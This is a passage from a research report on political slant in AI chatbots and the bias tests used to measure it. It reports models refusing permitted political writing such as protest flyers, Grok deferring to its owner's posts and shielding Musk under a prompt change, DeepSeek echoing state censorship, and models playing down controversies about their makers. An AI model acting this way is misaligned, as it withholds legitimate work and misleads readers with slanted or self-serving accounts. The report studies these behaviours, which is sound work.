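| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

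The other five models also supported most of these proposals. On average, their responses favoured both a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, positions that are hard to reconcile. This is probably because models tend to argue for whatever the request mentions. One of the study's "neutral" requests is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites support. Grok was the most prone to this, and wrote mostly one-sided support for 50 of the 107 proposals.

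That habit could explain some of Grok's high scores in the first four rows, but not its score in the last row, where Grok argued against a third legal gender and the other models argued for it. The last row is therefore the best evidence in the table that Grok's texts lean to the right on these subjects.

Chalmers University of Technology announced its researchers' results in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). All six models were nominally closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was practically as close to the right-wing Moderates, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. But the "middle" is partly a result of how the positions were measured. The voting guides give every party a position of ±1 or ±2 on each proposal, never 0, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points away from every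 party. A model that agreed with everything could also end up in the middle, because some proposals come from the left and others from the right. The result is good evidence that the models don't follow a party line and weaker evidence that they hold centrist views. Bruinsma and colleagues had also not yet finished checking Gemini's labels against human ones.

DeepSeek's positions were much like those of Claude, Gemini and Mistral, which come from American and French companies. Barmettler likewise found that a model's country of origin did not predict its answers to the Swiss policy questionnaire, in a study of 66 models from five countries (p = 0.872, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of a difference). The models agreed with one another more than members of the same Swiss party do.

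These results conflict less with those of Buyl and colleagues than they seem to. A model's origin may matter a great deal on subjects like Hong Kong's opposition, on which the Chinese government has a firm position, and hardly at all on ordinary policy such as Swiss pensions or Swedish dental care, on which it has none.

Grok isn't consistently conservative either. In Barmettler's study of Swiss referendums, it was one of the two models that answered "no" to nearly every proposal, whichever side it came from.

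### Which governments models will criticise

Several American models criticise American presidents more readily than foreign autocrats, the reverse of what one would expect if they shared their makers' views. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

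On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive group and 14% of those about the freer group. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reported the result, although Chile, Japan and Taiwan make "Western" a loose description. The average also hides big differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
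|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude wrote all five of the flyers requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. DeepSeek, which has a Chinese maker, showed about the same gap as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama, which have American makers. Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, so the company's ideology can't explain both.

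A model can refuse to attack a government without approving of it. When the Board asked whether people should support a government, the models that answered were more likely to recommend support in freer places. Llama never recommended supporting a restrictive government and nearly always cited human rights, yet it refused to write flyers against Xi. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive place, they often mentioned the danger to protesters.

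This looks more like caution than sympathy for autocrats, and the laws themselves may not trigger it. Claude refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, where criticising the government is legal, compared with 7.5% for the other four freer places. It may treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive. The Board says it cannot determine the causes, and warns that the reasons models give for refusing are unreliable.

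The Board did not test summaries. A model that won't write a protest flyer might still summarise an article about the protest accurately.

### Grok and its owner's wishes

Grok is the clearest case of an owner steering a model, because Musk complains about its answers in public and outsiders have been able to read its system prompts. In February 2025, a change to the system prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer reports that xAI blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee.

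Later that year, Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", a longstanding concern of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI also told Grok in July 2025 to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

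When summarizing the rent story, a model that followed that last instruction might treat the reporter's statement that rents have risen 31% as unreliable and attribute the figure to supporters of the cap, as the builders' version does.

*The New York Times* tested the effect of such instructions by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left (results quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). Instructions can evidently shift a model's politics within days, but imprecisely, and not always in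 the direction Musk wanted.

The original system prompt for Grok 4, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), let the model ignore users who demanded a partisan answer and told it to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Yet users found that Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering political questions. xAI then appears to have stopped this by changing the prompt, according to *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) quotes an instruction, dated 12 July 2025, that was added to the prompt for Grok's replies on X and says that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The addition suggests that some of Grok's earlier answers did.

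Some of Grok's slant seems to come from its training, not only from its system prompt. Bruinsma and colleagues reached Grok 4.3 through a programming interface, where the instructions from xAI's own apps don't normally apply, and it still stood apart. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two versions of Grok on abortion. Grok 3, tested in February 2026, took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question. Grok 4.3, tested in July, answered conservatives more often and took substantially different positions. The paper notes that the trend matches Musk's public statements. But xAI has not published the training data for either version, so nobody outside the company can say what xAI changed or why.

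The effect of Grok's wording is easiest to see in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its biographies of politicians with Wikipedia's. Both report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019, but Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's. That is far too confident, since a critic of DeWine could also have written Grokipedia's sentence. But the phrase does change the framing by presenting the law as a matter of conviction. The paper discusses whether such differences come from favouring one party, from exaggerating every politician's leaning or from Musk's politics. A model that exaggerated everyone's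 leaning would also make Democrats sound further left, which a conservative owner would not ask for.

### DeepSeek and Chinese censorship

DeepSeek's answers follow the Chinese government's line on China much more closely than they follow any party's line on Sweden. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found that DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite side. *DeepSeek for healthcare* describes another test, in which researchers asked DeepSeek about lead poisoning in the Chinese province of Shaanxi, where parents had protested. DeepSeek defended suppressing the protests and restricting news coverage, which it said would "prevent the spread of false information". A summary written from that point of view could leave out the parents' complaints.

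Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. An obvious possible explanation is the Chinese rules, in force since 2023, that require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which would not be expected if the Chinese models were simply worse or built for a different market.

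All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger, so the language of the question can't be its main cause. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove the law is responsible, because they observed the models at one point in time and could not compare them with versions built under other rules.

The refusals don't come only from a filter on DeepSeek's website. The Oversight Board reached the model through a cloud service, mostly on American servers and with the service's safety filters off, and the model still refused 35% of requests about restrictive places. A news app in another country that built its summaries on DeepSeek could therefore import some of the restrictions. Unlike with Grok, no public series of dated instructions shows how DeepSeek's developers produced this behaviour.

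### Which causes the evidence can tell apart

Language is the easiest cause to isolate, because a researcher can ask the same model the same question in two languages. In the test of nine models on 24 issues, changing the language shifted the models' positions more than any other change to the prompt. The effect varies greatly between models. When Barmettler asked models about the Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 98% of the time, and Mistral's model only 50%. A likely reason is the training text in each language. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues with Chinese state media, extra training text in one language changed answers in that language most.

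Researchers can also isolate the effect of an owner's instructions when they know the wording, as in the test of Grok's old system prompts, but they cannot isolate an owner's influence on training this way because a new version of a model differs from the old one in many respects.

The effects of Chinese law and of Chinese developers' own views are much harder to separate. A developer who agreed with the censors could build the same model as one who merely obeyed them. DeepSeek resembles Western models on Swedish policy, and Chinese models differ most from them on sensitive questions. These findings fit obedience better, but they don't rule out agreement.

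The views of the people who rate answers may explain why models from different countries resemble one another on ordinary policy. *Personality testing of large language models* cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which models leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, especially after training on human feedback. Barmettler also considers fine-tuning the leading explanation for the similarity. He argues that pretraining data is a less likely cause because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to the same German questions. That argument is not very strong, since companies in both places collect much of the same web text. Companies may also fine-tune their models on answers written by a competitor's model, which would give them the competitor's slant without their choosing it.

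There is almost no direct evidence about the makers' own views. To collect it, researchers would have to ask a company's engineers, raters and model the same political questions, and repeat this at several companies. If the models' answers matched the engineers' even where the raters disagreed with the engineers, that would be real evidence that models share their makers' views.

A company's interests may be easier to detect than its ideology. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators more than those about other companies. The Grok instruction that protected Musk in February 2025 had a similar effect. Someone who wants a summary of a news story about an AI company therefore has good reason to use a different company's model.

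## Developers' own bias tests and the outside tests that dispute them

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they train their models to be politically balanced, and each has published a test on which its own models did fairly well. In June 2026, *The Washington Post* published a simpler test in which OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The tests use different tasks and different definitions of bias, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

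### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, while letting users steer it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines political bias through five kinds of behaviour:

- dismissing the user's view in political terms, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- echoing the user's political stance and amplifying it
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
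- emphasising one view or leaving others out, when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one
- declining a political question without a good reason

The fourth, which OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage and which the tenants' version of the rent story shows, comes closest to slant in a news summary.

The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. One of the five is neutral, two lean mildly left or right, and two are emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative one, the user complains that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the borders safer. GPT-5 thinking, which reasons before it answers, graded each response from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI wrote reference answers to check that the grader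 worked as intended.

Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even OpenAI's own reference answers did not score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how biased any one of them is. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

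OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. For comparison, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues in a sample week, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the figure at about 10% on Election Day. If 5.75% of ChatGPT's responses are political, then by OpenAI's estimate up to 0.17% of those political responses could be biased. That is still very low, but OpenAI does not say how high a response had to score to count as biased.

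The test also leaves out web search, so it doesn't cover one of the main ways people get news from a chatbot. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still cites the 2025 test and gives no newer scores.

### How Anthropic trains Claude and tests it

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training in more detail. Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms instead of loaded ones where it can, to give political opinions only when asked, and to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. The company pursues these aims in two ways.

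Anthropic uses character training, a kind of fine-tuning that rewards Claude for answers that fit a written list of traits. One trait is trying to answer so that nobody could tell whether the model is conservative or liberal. Another is respecting traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. Anthropic also uses the system prompt on Claude.ai, which repeats the main aims in every conversation. It says this prompt can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. The company gives no scores for Claude without the character training, so outsiders can't tell how much that training contributes.

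Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposite sides. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about evidence. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other is to argue that it weakens healthcare. The model fails the pair if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

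In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares a pair of responses and assigns a probability to each of three options: A is better, B is better, or they are similarly helpful. The pair counts as even-handed if "similarly helpful" gets a probability above 0.5. A pair can therefore pass when Claude sees some advantage for A, as with probabilities of 0.40 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.55 for "similarly helpful". A pair with probabilities of 0.28, 0.27 and 0.45 fails, although neither response has a clear advantage.

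| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Its own | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its own | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | 66% |

Anthropic considers the top four about equal. It also measured how often models refused and how often they acknowledged the other side's arguments. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok to 9% for Llama. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments most often, in 46% of its responses.

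The main score doesn't show whether a model favours one party. A model that scores 95% fails about 68 of the 1,350 pairs, and its score would be the same whether those failures were evenly split or all favoured the Democrats. Anthropic has released the prompts and grading instructions, so other researchers could work out whether the failures favour one party, and which.

The scores have since risen close to the maximum. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In July, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) described that model's results on bias and related tests as comparable to those of Opus 4.8, and in September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 called that model slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. By October, Anthropic was reporting 99% for all three of its 5.5 models, according to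 *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a website run by AI models. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that figure. If Anthropic used the original 1,350 pairs, only about 14 failed, and the test can no longer distinguish good models from slightly better ones.

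### Models that grade their own company's models

In both tests, the developer used its own model to grade the answers. If Claude or GPT-5 has a slant, it may rate answers with the same slant as fair.

Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade some of the responses too. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, but most pairs were even-handed, so they would often have agreed by chance. If each had called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would have agreed on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). The actual agreement was a little over halfway from 82% to 100%, which matches Anthropic's reported kappa of 0.55. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time.

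The biggest disagreement was over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's appendix on the GPT-5 grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only said the issue was complicated, while Claude failed it. Claude's grading seems closer to the purpose of the test, since a model that argues for one side and hedges on the other isn't treating them equally. Still, Llama's 66% depends partly on how strict the grader is.

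Claude showed no sign of favouring its own family, since it ranked Gemini and Grok slightly higher. A bias that both graders share is harder to rule out, because Claude and GPT-5 learned from much of the same web text and could miss the same loaded phrase. Anthropic's check is still better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI reports no second grader and has published only a simplified version of its grading instructions.

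The Stochastic Parrot gave 36 pairs of mirror-image requests to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and had models from other companies grade the responses. A Qwen model judged Sonnet even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku on 34, and a Gemini model judged each even-handed on 35. With so few pairs, a score of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 82% to 98%, so these results only weakly support Anthropic's 99%. The site also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to write an email, repeating the request ten times for each party. Luna declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once.

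The system prompts are another reason for caution. Anthropic tested Claude with instructions to be neutral, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no instructions. Gemini still came first, but GPT-5 might have done better with a prompt like Claude's. A news app that uses Claude through Anthropic's programming interface doesn't get the Claude.ai prompt, and Anthropic lets such customers configure Claude to reflect their own views. So a score measured with Claude.ai's settings may not apply to that app's summaries.

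### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In the *Post*'s *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put 30 short, direct questions to six models. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth had written the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. A system prompt told the models to write at most 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, avoid the first person and leave "the essay" without a title. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

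OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the rest of its answers. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer healthcare, and it gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Arya gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers, even though its owner, the right-wing social network Gab, advertises it as built on conservative principles.

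The test has 30 questions, so each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points. When Schaul asked every question five times and had another model sort the answers, the proportions stayed much the same. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context.

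*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tested that objection by repeating the experiment and removing the restrictions one at a time. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the *Post* | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
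| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without any system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The system prompt's effect is surprising because none of its instructions mention politics. The word limit is the obvious explanation. In the essay's tests, the word "essay" also seemed to matter, perhaps because students learn to argue for one side in an essay, but that result was within the margin of error.

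The last row is more debatable. It keeps a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removes questions such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, to which most Republicans would also answer no. The percentages imply that the rule removed 11 of the 30 questions, and that these 11 had produced 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers. Removing them is reasonable if the aim is to measure favouritism between the parties, since rejecting a war of conquest doesn't favour the Democrats. But the 30% threshold is a judgment call, and a different threshold would have given a different result.

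The essay then had two newer models grade the remaining 95 GPT-5.5 answers more strictly, taking into account which side got the better evidence and what the answer recommended. By that standard, 67.4% of the answers were at least somewhat left of centre, although only 10.5% were solidly left. For Claude, 15.8% were slightly left of centre and 81.1% were even-handed. So the *Post* seems to have exaggerated how one-sided the models are in ordinary conversation, but the stricter grading still found a left lean, at least in GPT-5.5.

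The essay suggests several causes for the lean, including deference to experts, an international outlook and the politics of the San Francisco Bay Area, where most leading American developers are based. Another cause it suggests is the heavy fine-tuning developers use to make models avoid bigotry. On the web, the most recognisable bigotry often appears next to praise for Trump and links to ordinary conservative sites, so a model that learns to avoid hateful text might also tend to avoid ordinary conservative positions. Nobody has tested this, but it would fit the fine-tuning data for OLMo, in which much of the political text seems to be about equality and harmful requests.

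### How a model can pass one test and fail another

A model with the same political slant throughout can get different results depending on the test. Suppose a model slightly favours rent caps. Asked for one essay in favour of the cap and one against, it writes two equally good essays and passes Anthropic's test. Asked whether the state should cap rents, it sets out both sides and then recommends the cap. The *Post*'s method would count that answer as balanced because it contains both positions, while OpenAI's grader would probably mark it down for stating an opinion. If limited to 30 words, the model gives only its recommendation and best reason, and the *Post*'s method would count the answer as purely left-leaning.

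Real results differ in the same way. Of GPT-5.5's 95 answers, 15.8% lean left by one count and 67.4% by another. In the Swedish study, where the political writing tasks left room to present both sides, Chalmers University of Technology singled out OpenAI's model for its mostly neutral and balanced texts. In the *Post*'s test, however, OpenAI's model was the most one-sided of the six.

Critics of Anthropic's approach point out that a model can help both sides equally and still pick the left whenever someone makes it choose. An even-handedness score can't detect this. The companies can reply that they train their models not to choose, and that people seldom ask the models to. Anthropic found that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in its sample week. But such requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures, where voters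 know less and an AI's opinion may influence them more.

That reply is weaker for news summaries, because the model must choose what to include in a short summary even when nobody has asked for its opinion. The *Post*'s word limit is therefore more realistic than its critics allow. Few people ask a chatbot for a 30-word essay, but many read AI-written bullet points of about that length. If short answers omit the right-leaning side more often than long ones do, short summaries might too, though working from a source article should limit the effect.

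None of these tests can show whether AI summaries of news are neutral, because none is designed to measure how a model summarises an article it has been given. OpenAI and the *Post* ask questions, and the task categories that Anthropic lists include arguments, stories, analysis and jokes but not summaries. Anthropic's method would be fairly easy to adapt by building each pair from a left-leaning and a right-leaning article about the same event. The grader would need to see the articles as well as the summaries, since a summary may lack detail because the article does.

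### Federal rules and outside monitoring

American companies now have a commercial reason to prove that their models are neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance in December on putting these requirements into contracts. The order covers only government purchases, but the same companies also supply the public.

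OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests within four months of the order. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI", although Anthropic had been reporting political bias results since February 2025. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted in October that it was still unclear how companies could comply with the order.

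A rule requiring neutrality needs a way to measure it. GPT-5.5 could look close to neutral on a test like OpenAI's and heavily biased on the *Post*'s, so whoever picks the test largely decides who complies. The LessWrong essay warns that exaggerated findings could help the administration pressure developers into skewing their models to the right. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer users' questions (PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026)). That could extend the dispute over measurement to consumer products.

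Outside monitoring would reduce reliance on companies' own scores. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was working with three outside groups, including the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a review of how its models handle free expression and political conversations. But a single review goes out of date when the company releases a new model or edits a system prompt, which is why Metaxa and Engler call for ongoing monitoring. Maxim Lott's website *Tracking AI* already gives chatbots a political quiz every day and publishes the answers. It can catch a sudden change, but it has the usual weaknesses of political quizzes and doesn't cover summaries.

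A monitor for news summaries could give each chatbot and browser the same new articles from outlets on both sides every day, and publish the summaries next to the originals. Because the articles would be new, developers could not train their models on the test in advance, as they could with a fixed set of public prompts. The work is feasible, since Xia and colleagues have already collected browser summaries automatically on a large scale. Finding a measure of slant that both parties accept would be harder, and people from both sides would have to check a sample of the summaries regularly.

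## Experiments on readers of AI texts

### Whether readers notice slant

Democrats and Republicans largely agree about which way chatbots lean. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, had 24 models answer 30 contested political questions. They then showed the answers to 10,007 Americans in head-to-head comparisons and collected 180,126 ratings (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people in both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger lean, but party loyalty is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Democrats had no partisan reason to see a lean at all.

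OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer 2025, people rated Grok the furthest left, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. Bruinsma and colleagues found that a later version of Grok leaned right, but they tested it on Swedish issues and used a different method.

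Some of the slant that people noticed came from omissions. Alibaba's model generated an argument for abolishing the death penalty that left out victims' families and the question of whether executions deter crime, and people rated the answer as left-leaning.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words like "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often. People found them better and less slanted, with the largest drop in perceived slant among Republicans. In the late-summer test, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to the answers that people judged unslanted.

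This is encouraging for developers, but it is easier to make a summary sound neutral than to make it complete. A summary could call the rent bill "a complex issue with strong views on both sides" and leave out the forecast of 8% fewer new homes, and people who hadn't read the article might well rate it as neutral.

Seeing two answers side by side also helps people spot a slant, because each may include something the other leaves out. People reading the news usually see only one summary.

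### One article in four versions

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT and Grok rewrite a real news article about local officials preparing for disasters with less federal help. The four rewritten versions were either neutral or highly emotional in tone, and either balanced or one-sided. Each was read by 45 people, and another 45 read the original. Each person saw only one version, and none knew at first that a model had changed anything.

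The table shows how biased and how trustworthy readers found the article, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Bias | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 |
| Emotional, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 |
| Emotional, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 |

None of the differences between versions was statistically significant. The calm, one-sided version most resembles the tenants' version of the rent story, since it omits the opposing view without using heated language. Readers rated it almost exactly as biased as the original.

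Emotional language did affect how readers felt. On a scale from 1 to 5, disgust averaged 2.62 for the original and 3.36 for both emotional versions. Xia and colleagues found that browsers' summaries usually changed tone in the other direction, reducing anger.

With 45 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized differences, so readers may still have noticed the one-sidedness slightly. Some answers may also be unreliable. Readers rated every version as both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy, which may mean that some chose similar numbers for every question. Khatiwada and colleagues also discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written comments, some because a chatbot had clearly written them. All the versions came from one article, on a subject the researchers chose partly because it wasn't too polarising.

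Khatiwada and colleagues then told readers of the four rewrites that a language model had changed the article, showed them the original and asked for new ratings. The abstract reports that trust improved modestly, but in the results it fell slightly, by about 0.26 points on average. The fall was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.042), but a broader analysis showed no reliable effect of disclosure. Because readers saw the original at the same time, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the disclosure from that of comparing the two texts.

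The disclosure made readers suspicious, but not of the slanted versions in particular. A label that only mentions AI does not indicate which side a text favours. Readers of the neutral, balanced version rated it 4.85 out of 7 for partisanship, the highest average of the four versions, though the differences were again not significant.

### Warnings about bias

A warning about a chatbot's purpose or politics has more effect than a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that a chatbot was meant to persuade people reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested, while the estimated effect of a label was small. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made them push back more and reduced its persuasive effect by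 28%.

In that experiment, however, ChatGPT was correcting a mistake, so the warning helped people keep a false belief. Similarly, someone who has heard that chatbots lean left might read a summary and dismiss the housing department's figure of 31% along with a slanted sentence about the rent bill.

Without a warning, people may be less guarded with AI than with one another. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed opinion questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. The finding may not apply to people who read summaries, since they aren't in a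 conversation.

### Summaries of two historical events

The best evidence that a model's ordinary slant can change opinions comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

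Each person read either Wikipedia accounts or one of three kinds written by GPT-4o. For the default kind, the researchers gave the model only the role of a "historian and teacher". For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data. All the accounts were factually accurate. After each one, readers answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

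| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| Default AI | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The averages would differ by 0.10 if one reader in ten moved one step, say from "moderate" to "somewhat liberal", and the other nine didn't move. If you picked one reader of the default text and one reader of Wikipedia at random, the first would be the more liberal about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a small difference between two averages on either side of 3.5.

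The estimate is also imprecise. If the four groups were equal in size, the 95% margin of error is about 0.09 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default text had no significant effect on any group. Smaller groups give less precise results, so this doesn't contradict the overall finding, but it does make it less certain. The evidence that the deliberately liberal text had an effect is stronger, since it moved all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative text had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative.

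The experiment also had no group that answered the questions without reading anything, and Wikipedia isn't certain to be neutral. The results therefore show that people who read the default AI text ended up more liberal than people who read Wikipedia, but not which text changed readers' views.

Both events were also protests for causes associated with the left, which may have made a sympathetic account more likely. Shu and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o write about other events, including protests against unions and riots against Black Americans, and its default accounts still tended to have a liberal framing. But the researchers didn't test those accounts on readers. Most people know little about a strike in 1919, so an account of it may influence them more than a summary of a familiar dispute over rent or immigration would.

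### Summaries above search results

Spiro and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, used mock search pages, which come closer to how people see AI summaries every day. They showed 2,004 people search results on four debated topics, with or without an AI summary that took a particular stance. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance than those of people who saw none. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle.

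Unlike the history experiment, this one included a group that received no summary. However, the researchers chose the summaries' stances, so the results show what effect a slanted summary can have but don't measure how slanted real summaries are.

Readers are also less able to guard against a slanted summary than an open argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The tenants' version of the rent story fits neither description well, because everything in it is true but readers can't weigh what it leaves out.

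### Eight weeks of covert argument

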